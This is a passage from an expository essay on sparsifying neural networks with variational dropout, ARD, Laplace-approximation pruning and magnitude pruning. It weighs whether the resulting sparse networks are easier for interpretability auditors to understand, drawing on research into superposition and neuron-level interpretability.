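Because training uses random batches of data, it never brings a weight exactly to zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for deleting weights. Molchanov and colleagues delete a weight when log r exceeds 3, meaning its noise variance is more than 20 times its squared mean. In ordinary dropout, this corresponds to switching the weight off more than 95% of the time.

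On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method kept one weight in 280 of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and the error fell from 0.80% to 0.75%. It kept one weight in 68 of a fully connected network, and the error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it kept one weight in 48 of a network with 15 layers, and the error stayed at 7.3%. This larger network had to start from a trained dense network, because when it started from random weights, the method deleted many of them before training could make them useful.

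These shares are far below the 32% of truly zero weights that ARD keeps in a linear model with orthogonal features, so that figure does not apply to deep networks. One likely reason is that the weights of a deep network are redundant, so once some of them fit the data, the rest can improve the fit only a little.

Molchanov and colleagues also assigned random labels to the training images, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Networks with ordinary dropout did so, but sparse variational dropout deleted every weight and gave the same prediction for every image. When training started from a network that had already memorised the labels, the memorised solution survived, but with a worse value of the objective than an empty network has. An empty network has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, on each of MNIST's 60,000 training images, roughly 138,000 nats in all. Memorising could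 remove most of this loss, but the penalty on the weights it needed was larger than the reduction. The objective therefore discourages wholesale memorisation, which is mildly good news for an auditor. It may still keep a few weights that store a few odd examples, since the penalty on these is far smaller.

### An improper prior and its replacement by ARD

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, proved that a prior proportional to 1/|w| makes the posterior improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and non-zero at w = 0. Near zero the likelihood is almost constant, and the area under 1/|w| between a small number ε and 1 is log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) notes that standard network architectures meet this condition on the likelihood. Molchanov and colleagues therefore maximise a bound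 on a quantity that does not exist.

Cutting the prior off just above zero makes the posterior proper but gives absurd results. Suppose the cutoff excludes weights with magnitudes below 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest that ordinary computer arithmetic represents. A weight with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1 then has about 80% of its posterior within a millionth of zero, whereas ARD keeps this weight at 1.5. Hron and colleagues call such pathologies "generally irredeemable", though they agree the algorithm works in practice.

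Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, repaired the method by returning to the ARD prior, with its separate variance v for each weight. For one weight, the KL divergence from this prior is

KL = ½ [ log(v/σ²) + (μ² + σ²)/v − 1 ]

Empirical Bayes chooses the v that maximises the bound, which is the v that minimises this divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = μ² + σ². The last two terms then cancel, and each weight costs

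½ log(1 + μ²/σ²)

nats. The cost is zero when μ is zero and rises with the ratio of the mean to its uncertainty. Training maximises the average log-likelihood minus the sum of these costs.

For a single weight with an estimate z and a standard error of 1, the true posterior is Gaussian, so the bound is exact and reproduces ordinary ARD. An estimate of 2 gives μ = 1.5, σ² = 0.75 and v = 3, with a penalty of ½ log 4, or 0.69 nats. An estimate of 0.8 gives μ = 0. For a surviving weight, r equals 1/v, so deleting weights with log r above 3 means deleting those with v below 0.05. In this simple case, the cut-off only raises the size of estimate a weight needs to survive from 1 standard error to about 1.02.

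The penalty in sparse variational dropout is the ARD cost plus an extra term of at most 0.64 nats per weight. Molchanov and colleagues presented their fixed prior as protection against the overfitting that can occur with empirical Bayes, but because the two penalties are so close, it can provide little such protection. Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks with each penalty from the same random starting weights and got similar results, which the table compares with those of the original paper.

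| Network and data | Method | Error (%) | Original weights per surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Variational dropout, Molchanov and colleagues | 0.75 | 280 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Variational dropout, Kharitonov and colleagues | 0.81 | 136 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | ARD, Kharitonov and colleagues | 0.76 | 132 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Variational dropout, Molchanov and colleagues | 7.3 | 48 |
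| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Variational dropout, Kharitonov and colleagues | 8.08 | 38 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | ARD, Kharitonov and colleagues | 7.75 | 34 |

Two papers applied the same method to the same small network, but one reported twice as many surviving weights as the other. They used different training schedules and different cut-offs for deleting weights. Kharitonov and colleagues deleted weights whose mean had an absolute value below 0.01, and the effect of that rule depends on the scale of each layer's inputs.

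On CIFAR-10, the penalty was also multiplied by 0.05, because the full penalty made the network fit too poorly. This has the same effect on the solution as counting every training image twenty times. In the one-weight case, it lowers the threshold from 1 standard error to 0.22, which about 82% of truly zero weights would pass. Training with the scaled penalty does not maximise a bound on the evidence, so a surviving weight may have improved the fit by only a fortieth of a nat, rather than the half a nat that survival implies under the full penalty.

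Kharitonov and colleagues avoided this scaling in another version, which puts a Gamma distribution over each precision and still picks the single best value. Raising one of the distribution's parameters from 0.505 to 0.520 cut the surviving weights from one in 52 to one in 136, while the error rose only from 7.46% to 7.94%. Nothing in the data determines which count is right.

*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a different fix, a two-level prior that makes the KL divergence finite. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) lists the version with fitted precisions as ARD variational dropout.

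### The Laplace approximation

MacKay's Gaussian around the best-fitting weights is a Laplace approximation. Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, used it to train modern image networks for pruning, with the formula

log p(data) ≈ log p(data, w\*) − ½ log |P/2π|, with P = H + diag(α)

Here w\* is the best-fitting set of weights, α lists the prior precisions, and H is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at w\*. When P is large, only a narrow range of weights fits the data, and the evidence is lower.

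The difficulty is the size of H. Dhahri and colleagues first use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which builds H mainly from first derivatives of the network's outputs and never gives negative curvature. They then simplify it in one of two ways. The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and ignores interactions between weights. The Kronecker-factored version treats each layer separately and represents its curvature as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 600 inputs and 600 outputs, the full matrix has about 130 billion entries, the two factors together have 720,000, and the diagonal has 360,000.

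Training alternates between updating the weights and adjusting the precisions to raise the approximate evidence. The researchers tried one precision for the whole network, one per layer, one per unit and one per weight. For removing single weights, they recommend one precision per weight with the diagonal curvature as a safe default.

This procedure makes unneeded weights small but leaves their removal to a separate step. The pruning score of weight i is

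Sᵢ = Pᵢᵢ wᵢ²

Half of this score estimates the drop in log posterior, in nats, from setting weight i to zero and leaving the others unchanged. With diagonal curvature, 1/Pᵢᵢ is the posterior variance σ², so the score equals μ²/σ², or 1/r. The variational and Laplace methods therefore score a weight by the same ratio, and a cut-off of log r = 3 corresponds to a score of 0.05. Dhahri and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring weights until a chosen percentage is gone, instead of applying a fixed cut-off. They therefore set the final count in advance, as in methods that keep only the k largest weights during training.

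The next table shows their accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet (a common type of image network) on CIFAR-10, without further training after pruning. "Ordinary training" means training without fitted precisions.

| Training | Pruning score | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | S | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 66.3 |
| Evidence | Size of weight | 91.6 | 89.2 | 81.8 | 41.8 |
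| Ordinary | S | 88.1 | 64.1 | 37.5 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary | Size of weight | 88.2 | 61.6 | 32.9 | 16.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the training. At 95% sparsity, even the simplest score does more than twice as well on a network trained with the evidence as the better score does on an ordinary one. Fitting the precisions evidently makes the network depend on fewer weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it. Dhahri and colleagues report that retraining narrows the gap but does not close it.

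The last column also matters to auditors, because an explanation of a network that has lost 24 points of accuracy need not apply to the original. Pruning helps an audit only if the pruned network is the one people will use, or if someone shows that the two networks compute their answers in the same way.

### Comparison with magnitude pruning

The simplest way to make a network sparse is magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights during or after training. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared it with sparse variational dropout on two tasks that were large at the time, English-to-German translation with a Transformer and ImageNet classification with ResNet-50. They ran over 4,000 experiments in total.

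On the Transformer, magnitude pruning did better than variational dropout from 80% sparsity upwards. On ResNet-50, variational dropout did as well or better, and its accuracy stayed above 70% with less than 4% of the weights, while the dense network's was 76.7%. Part of its advantage came from removing fewer weights from the first and last layers. When the researchers gave magnitude pruning a similar allocation by hand and trained for one and a half times as long, it beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels.

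Variational dropout also needed more compute, taking 312 processor-hours (9.75 hours on 32 processors) to train ResNet-50, compared with 100 for magnitude pruning. Gale and colleagues tested the version with the 1/|w| prior, but its penalty is similar to that of variational ARD, which suggests that variational ARD would have performed much the same.

Later work has improved the Bayesian methods but has not reversed this finding at scale. The evidence-trained networks of Dhahri and colleagues do much better than magnitude pruning at high sparsity, but their ResNet results are for CIFAR-10, a far smaller task than ImageNet. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, also used only CIFAR-10, to limit computation. They trained variational networks, deleted 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values, and repeated this twenty times,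 leaving about 1.2% of the weights. Ranking weights by |μ|/σ gave about the same accuracy as ranking them by |μ| alone, so taking uncertainty into account helped little.

In one control experiment, Kuhn and colleagues randomly shuffled the positions of the surviving weights within each layer and retrained the network. In the two convolutional networks, the shuffled patterns came close to the original pattern's accuracy, although the original remained the best. The number of surviving weights in each layer mattered much more than which weights survived. If so, an auditor who finds a connection between two particular units in such a network cannot infer that the task required it. Shuffling reduced accuracy much more in the third network, a vision transformer.

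### Removing weights and removing units

Most of these results concern the removal of individual weights, which leaves the units in place. Deleting 99% of the 360,000 weights at random from the earlier layer of 600 inputs and 600 units leaves 3,600 weights, an average of six per unit. Only about one or two units lose all their inputs, so an auditor still has almost 1,200 inputs and units to describe, though each has few connections.

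Removing units can also produce this count. If 60 of the inputs and 60 of the units remain, with all the connections between them, there are again 3,600 weights. The auditor now has a tenth as many things to describe, but each unit combines 60 inputs, and features may have to share the remaining units.

Dhahri and colleagues tested removing whole units and convolutional channels, scoring each group by the sum of its weights' scores. This is more drastic than removing single weights, so they pruned gradually during training and removed the same percentage from every layer except the last, which they left intact. On a small network, this cut computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20 with little loss of accuracy. Engineers often prefer to remove whole units because ordinary processors run a smaller dense network faster but gain little speed from zeros scattered through a large one.

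### How much a count leaves out

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed measuring simplicity differently, by the length of the message that a receiver who already has the inputs would need to reconstruct the targets. The message contains the network's weights, followed by the errors the network makes with those weights. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise can be sent with few digits. In their scheme, the expected length of the part of the message that contains the weights is the KL divergence between q and the prior, the same term that appears in the variational bound.

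The ARD penalty on a weight is therefore also a message length, of ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²) bits. The weight with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75 takes exactly one bit, and a weight whose mean is ten times its standard deviation takes 3.3 bits. By this measure, a network with a few precisely tuned weights may be no simpler than one with many rough ones, and counting the weights would not reveal this.

But this calculation assumes that the receiver already knows the prior. ARD fits a separate prior variance to every weight after seeing the data, so the sender would also have to transmit those variances, which the calculation leaves out. The sender must at least specify which weights are not zero. If 1% of a million weights survive, identifying which 10,000 they are takes about 80,800 bits, or eight bits per surviving weight, which is more than many of the weights' values take.

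Counting the bits needed to specify the weights' positions would also make the selection much stricter. Adding one more weight to the 10,000 lengthens the list of positions by 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats. To offset this increase alone, the weight's estimate must be about three standard errors from zero, whereas ARD requires only one. A threshold of three standard errors also removed nearly all the spurious weights in the linear example with 1,000 weights.

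If each value takes 16 bits, the full message is about 241,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. This is about 1/66 of the size of the dense network, rather than the 1/100 implied by the count of surviving weights. The message specifies the network's output on every possible input, but not what any unit is for. A short message only makes that explanation easier to look for.

The count also depends on which weights are included. A surviving weight has no effect if it leads to a unit with no surviving outputs. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore count only weights on active paths, which are unbroken chains of weights from an input to an output. By this count, their MNIST networks kept about 0.09% of the weights, whereas an earlier study of a related network without their extra connections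 had reported about 10%. They caution that the gap may not reflect a real difference between the methods, and attribute much of it to the new way of counting.

### Direct evidence on readable circuits

In the studies of deep ARD described above, Molchanov and colleagues and Kharitonov and colleagues report sparsity and error rates. Dhahri and colleagues also report computational requirements and tests of the networks' uncertainty estimates. None of the three groups reports ablating units to find out what they do, or describes the mechanism behind a behaviour. Their results show that ARD can leave few weights in a deep network, but give no direct evidence that these weights form circuits a person can understand.

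A direct test would train the same architecture with ARD, with magnitude pruning and with no pruning, match the accuracies, and compare how well people can describe the circuits and predict the effects of ablations. Without such a test, conclusions about ARD have to rest on networks that researchers made sparse by other means. The results of Dhahri and colleagues suggest some caution in applying findings from those networks to ARD. In their evidence-trained networks, pruning by the Bayesian score and pruning by weight size gave similar accuracy up to 90% sparsity, but at 99% sparsity the Bayesian score gave 66% accuracy and weight size gave 42%. At high sparsity, the two rules must have kept different weights, and so possibly different circuits.

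The closest Bayesian work to a claim of interpretability is that of Høyheim and colleagues, who use a different prior. Each weight in their networks has an on/off switch, and the prior is

p(w) = ψ N(0, τ²) + (1 − ψ) δ₀

where ψ is the prior probability that the switch is on, and δ₀ puts all its probability on exactly zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. Training estimates the probability that each switch is on, given the data, and the sparse network keeps the weights for which this exceeds one half. An ARD prior gives exact zeros only when a fitted variance reaches zero, while this prior gives zero a definite probability from the start. It also charges for positions. With ψ at 1%, turning a switch on costs log 99, or 4.6 nats, the same as the price of one more position in the message above.

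Høyheim and colleagues also connect the inputs directly to every layer, so that a simple relationship does not have to pass through all the nonlinear functions. In a test with four inputs, where the correct class depended only on x₁ + x₂, the usual version of their method cut 1,544 weights to 2, leaving a model that anyone can read, and classified 99.9% of cases correctly. However, the new prior does not solve ARD's problem with overlapping features. When they made x₃ almost a copy of x₁, with a correlation of about 0.99, the method also kept x₃ in all ten runs, although x₃ had no effect of its own on the class.

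A slightly harder task made the networks much less readable. The class now depended on x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₁² + x₂², and the networks reached 99.8% accuracy with a median of 45 weights, ranging from 25 to 74 over ten runs. Although the rule is short, the networks had to build its products and squares from S-shaped functions, and no single weight corresponds to a term of the formula. The networks differed so much in size that they cannot all have built the rule in the same way.

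On several real datasets, the networks became readable because the new method removed their hidden layers. For a dataset on breast cancer, a median of 4 weights remained, all running directly from an input to the output. The accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 93.0% for the method of Dhahri and colleagues with 140 weights, but the test set had only 57 cases, so the difference is two patients. For photographs of happy, surprised and neutral faces, the new method kept 24 of 969,112 weights, again with no hidden units. Many of the pixels it used to recognise happiness lay around the mouth. This linear model was simple to explain because it missed much of what the pictures contain. It was right 59.5% of the time, while the method of Dhahri and colleagues reached 64.7% with 5,608 weights, and a convolutional network whose final layers used the new method reached about 75%.

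MNIST falls in between, with a median of 887 weights, some of them nonlinear, and 96.7% accuracy. The method of Dhahri and colleagues reached 98.0% with 22,608 weights. Høyheim and colleagues note that such comparisons cannot show which design choice made the difference. They also map the pixels that each digit's score depends on, and judge the maps by whether the regions look sensible.

They can also explain single predictions exactly if the hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any input, some units are off and the others are linear, so the network is linear in a small region around that input. Its slopes there show exactly how much each input contributes, and drawing random weights from the posterior gives a margin of error for each slope. This is more reliable than fitting a separate, simpler model to imitate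 the network.

The slopes hold only as long as no unit switches on or off. In a network that predicted the age of abalone (a shellfish), the slope for meat weight was different for each of the three animals the researchers examined. An auditor could cover every possible input to a very small network by checking every combination of on and off units. Ten hidden units have at most 1,024 combinations, but 100 could have about 10³⁰, and the auditor would then learn little about the other predictions from exact explanations of a few.

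Høyheim and colleagues point out that the slopes describe how each input affects the output, not how the inputs interact inside the network. Their results also depended on whether the switches started mostly on or mostly off. They have defined active paths only for fully connected layers. When they combined their method with convolutional or transformer layers, accuracy on images improved, but they could no longer get the explanations.

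## Two networks with four weights each, one readable and one not

A person may be able to say what the hidden units represent in one network but not in another with the same number of surviving weights. Two networks with four weights each demonstrate this, and they are small enough that we can compare their evidence by hand.

Suppose the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1 and are never both 1 in the training data. For example, a could mark a legal document and b a recipe. The network has to copy a to its first output and b to its second. Its hidden units are linear, so each passes on a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output applies the ReLU function.

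One solution gives each input its own hidden unit:

h₁ = a and h₂ = b, with outputs ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂)

Another solution uses a single unit for both inputs:

h = a − b, with outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h)

The two networks, called the separate network and the shared network, each have two weights into the hidden layer and two out of it, all of size 1.

| a, b | Separate: h₁, h₂ | Separate: outputs | Shared: h | Shared: outputs |
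|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 (never in training) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Both networks get the three training cases right, so no test on similar data can tell them apart. When both inputs are 1, the separate network outputs (1, 1), but in the shared network the inputs cancel and it outputs (0, 0).

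The shared unit is polysemantic. A value of 1 means a legal document, −1 means a recipe, and 0 means neither or both. With only four weights, an auditor can find the problem by algebra, since the first output is ReLU(a − b), which is positive only when there is a legal document and no recipe. In a large network, nobody can multiply out every path, so an auditor has to describe the units one at a time and combine the descriptions. An auditor who had studied the shared unit on the training data might say that positive values mean a is present and negative values mean b is present. That description is true of every training case, but it doesn't show that the network will detect neither when both are present.

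### Which network the evidence favours

ARD can produce either network by deleting four of the eight weights in the same starting network, which has two hidden units. We start with the version that has one precision per weight, and assume that the noise is negligible, so only weights that fit the training data almost exactly contribute to the evidence. In both the separate and the shared network, the two weights on the path from a to the first output must multiply to 1, and so must the two on the path from b to the second output. Given the same prior variances, the evidence for the two networks differs only because of the signs the weights can take.

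In the separate network, the two weights on a path can both be positive or both be negative, which makes four combinations for the two paths. In the shared network, the two paths must also have opposite signs, because otherwise a would switch on b's output, so only two combinations work. The priors are symmetric around zero, so every combination contributes equally, and the separate network has exactly twice the evidence, a difference in log evidence of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

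More training data of the same kind would not increase this lead, because both networks already fit such data perfectly. A single example with both inputs present would matter far more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shared network's errors of 1 on both outputs would lower its log likelihood by 100 nats. A Laplace approximation around one solution misses the extra combinations of signs and gives an exact tie. Because the networks are so nearly tied, the starting point of the optimisation could determine which one ARD returns.

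Now suppose that all four weights touching a hidden unit share one precision, so that ARD keeps or removes whole units. The separate network needs both units, so it also keeps four connections that it does not use, such as the one from b to h₁. These unused weights share the wide prior that the useful weights need. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, a weight has only about a 4% chance of lying within 0.05 of zero. The resulting penalty is 3.2 nats per unused connection, or about 13 nats for all four. The shared network avoids this penalty because it drops one unit and uses every connection of the other, and it leads by about 12 nats.

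This comparison assumes that the unused connections must stay close to zero, which keeps the separate network readable but is not required by the training data. A negative weight from b to h₁ pushes the first output below zero when b is present, and the ReLU turns that into zero. If we count every two-unit network that fits the data, and give both units the same prior variance, the total evidence for these networks is only about 0.1 nats above that of the shared network.

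However, hardly any of those two-unit networks are readable, because their units usually mix a and b. In one, the units are 0.71a + 0.71b and 0.71a − 0.71b, and the outputs recover a and b by adding and subtracting the two. This network copies its inputs correctly even when both are 1. When all of a unit's weights share one precision, this network's eight weights have the same prior density as the separate network's four ones and four zeros, so ARD does not favor the readable version.

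### Superposition and rare features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shared network as the smallest case of superposition. They set out to demonstrate what earlier papers had only proposed, using small networks trained on artificial data, where the true features are known. Their networks compress a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden values h and then reconstruct it:

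h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + c)

where W holds the weights and c holds one constant per output. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with more important features counting for more.

With two features and one hidden unit, the network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both with W = [1, −1], which is the shared network. The better choice depends on feature sparsity, which is how rarely the features occur in the data, not how many weights are zero.

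The trade-off is easy to calculate for two equally important, independent features that are each present with probability d. The shared unit makes errors only when both are present, and each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the average squared error is d²/3. A unit that keeps one feature and always outputs the average for the other has an error of d/3 − d²/4. When each feature is present 10% of the time, sharing has an error of 0.003, compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature. When both are always present, sharing is worse, at 0.333 compared with 0.083.

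The two errors are equal at d = 4/7. Once features are rarer than this, the other solution becomes better, and the weight on the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found similarly sharp switches in trained networks when they varied the rarity and importance of the features. They also found that networks tend to store features in opposite directions when the features never occur together, as in the four-weight example.

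Larger networks use more complicated arrangements. With five features and two hidden units, the networks kept only the two most important features when all were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

ARD with one precision per weight could discourage the pentagon, which needs 18 non-zero weights into and out of the hidden layer. If the network has units to spare, giving each of the five features its own unit takes only 10. Separating an opposite pair saves no weights, because two features use four weights whether they share a unit or have one each. Removing weights therefore discourages spreading features over many units but does little to stop two features from sharing one.

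Networks can also compute with shared units. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, every unit handled a single feature, but when each feature was present only 0.1% of the time, every unit was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many units had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its main feature, so examining only those activations makes the unit appear to handle a single feature.

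Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their small networks by penalising the hidden activations, which raised the error. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### What pruning does to shared units

Deleting a weight makes a network sparser but can make it harder to read. Suppose an earlier layer outputs x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. A unit that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ responds to a alone. If pruning removes the second weight, the unit computes 0.5a + 0.5b and responds to both a and b.

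In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied this effect in small networks that evaluate logical formulas. Each formula is true if all four variables in at least one of its clauses are true. A layer in front of the pruned weights mixes the variables in a known way, so Bebchuk and Shavit can calculate the effect of every original variable on every hidden unit. A unit that helps detect a clause has a recognisable pattern of positive and negative effects, which they call a code. One unit can carry codes for several clauses.

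In one run, the dense network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the first layer's weights destroyed some of the codes and cut the accuracy to 72.5%. Bebchuk and Shavit then reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained them, which raised the accuracy to 96.3%. But the retrained network had quite different codes, and some units still carried several. An explanation of the dense network's units would have been wrong for the sparse one, despite their similar accuracy.

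Bebchuk and Shavit also compared two sparse networks of the same width, each with 256 first-layer weights. One kept a random set of connections, and the other kept connections chosen from a trained dense network by a curvature-based score. This score is closely related to the pruning score that Dhahri and colleagues use with the Laplace approximation. The networks were 73.6% and 76.7% accurate, but only about a tenth of the codes found in either network appeared on the same unit in both. Some of the difference is just codes moving from one unit to another. That has little effect on the network's answers, but it matters to an auditor who labels units.

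Such differences are much clearer in the calculated effects of the variables than in the raw weights. An auditor of a real network sees the weights but has no list of the true features from which to calculate these effects. Bebchuk and Shavit do not claim that the same codes will appear in larger networks, and none of their networks used ARD.

### How mixed the neurons of real language models are

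The objection from superposition has less force if most units in real networks have one meaning anyway. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they do. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, and estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model from 2019.

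Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image network InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. After changing the architecture, but not the network's size or training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things. This is direct evidence against the idea that a shortage of units forces unrelated features together, at least in that network. The 90% figure is less firm because it comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata notes, depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

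The shared unit in the four-weight example would pass this test as two clean poles, because its positive pole signals only a and its negative pole signals only b. The network would still give the wrong answer when both inputs are present.

The same is true of a second measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for instance, makes the same contribution for unrelated inputs. It promotes the word "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Looking at contributions makes many apparently polysemantic neurons easier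 to describe. However, the shared unit also never signals a and b at once, which is why the training data do not reveal its flaw.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports more systematic tests on another Qwen model. This model routes each piece of text through a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and find that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. Units with one main feature and several minor ones showed the same pattern in the small networks of Elhage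 and colleagues, so strong activations that are easy to describe do not rule out superposition.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear description, an auditor has far more descriptions to combine in a larger model.

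For a single narrow behaviour, the number can be much smaller. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the activations of the others with averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. These circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers had measured neurons too late, after the layer had mixed their activations. The main tests used sentences built from templates, with 40 held-out pairs per task. They show that the circuit gives the right answers but do not establish that it covers every input.

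These results considerably weaken the claim that neurons are the wrong parts to examine. If most neurons in a large model have a describable role, the weights between them may be describable too, and ARD would leave fewer weights to describe. But the models in these studies were unpruned and had many neurons. ARD with one precision per unit can leave far fewer units, and it is unknown whether the roles of those units would be as easy to describe.

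The results also give less support to an auditor's claims about untested inputs. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Clean neurons can help with part of that task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. An auditor needs only one informative neuron to find a hidden behaviour, but can't rule one out without knowing what all the relevant neurons do together, including on combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

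## Pruned image networks, whose units became no easier to interpret

Even if most units of a dense network have a role that someone can describe, pruning may change what they respond to. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* on ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They considered three possibilities. Removing superfluous weights might expose a simpler function, making the units easier to interpret. It might force the network to fit its concepts into fewer weights, making the units harder to interpret. Or it might make no difference until the network began to lose accuracy.

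### Counting interpretable units

Frankle and Bau trained the network, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. They repeated this cycle, known as lottery-ticket pruning, many times. Because the sparse network relearns almost from the start, its units can take on new roles. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained and the network was still as accurate as the original. With 10% remaining, its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

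They used network dissection, a method Bau and others introduced in 2017, to decide which units were interpretable. It uses images with pixel-level labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method marks the pixels where a unit's activation is among its highest 0.5% and compares them with the pixels that carry each label. The score for a label is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. A unit counts as interpretable if its score for at least one label exceeds 0.05.

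That threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and 1,000 pixels are labeled "dog", an overlap of 96 pixels is enough to pass, so over 90% of what the unit marks may be something else. The method also ignores all but the strongest activations, so a unit that responds strongly to one feature and weakly to several others can pass.

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units near the end of the network, in three versions trained from different random starts. The number of interpretable units changed little until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The number of different concepts the units detected followed the same pattern. Removing weights that were unnecessary for accuracy evidently did not reduce this kind of interpretability, but it did not improve it either.

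Individual units changed more than the totals. After 89% of the weights were pruned, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the original labels still held. An auditor who had labelled the units of the dense network would have to label them again.

The experiment tested only what single units respond to. After eight rounds of pruning, a typical unit has roughly a sixth as many incoming weights. This might make it easier to work out how the unit detects dogs, or what the next layer does with the result, but Frankle and Bau did not trace any circuits or ablate any units. They also note that removing whole units might have quite different effects. The results may not carry over to ARD either, because unlike magnitude pruning, it may delete a large weight that the data barely determine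 and keep a small one that they determine precisely.

A later test on GoogLeNet, an older image network, had much the same result. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed single weights, whole channels or the inputs to channels. They measured interpretability with an automated score of how well example images predict what else will activate a unit. The score's correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. But the score was also high for pruned networks that had not been retrained and made almost random predictions. A unit that responds to one colour is easy to describe even if the network cannot recognise anything, so being able to describe units does not guarantee being able to explain the network's decisions.

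### Circuits in pruned networks

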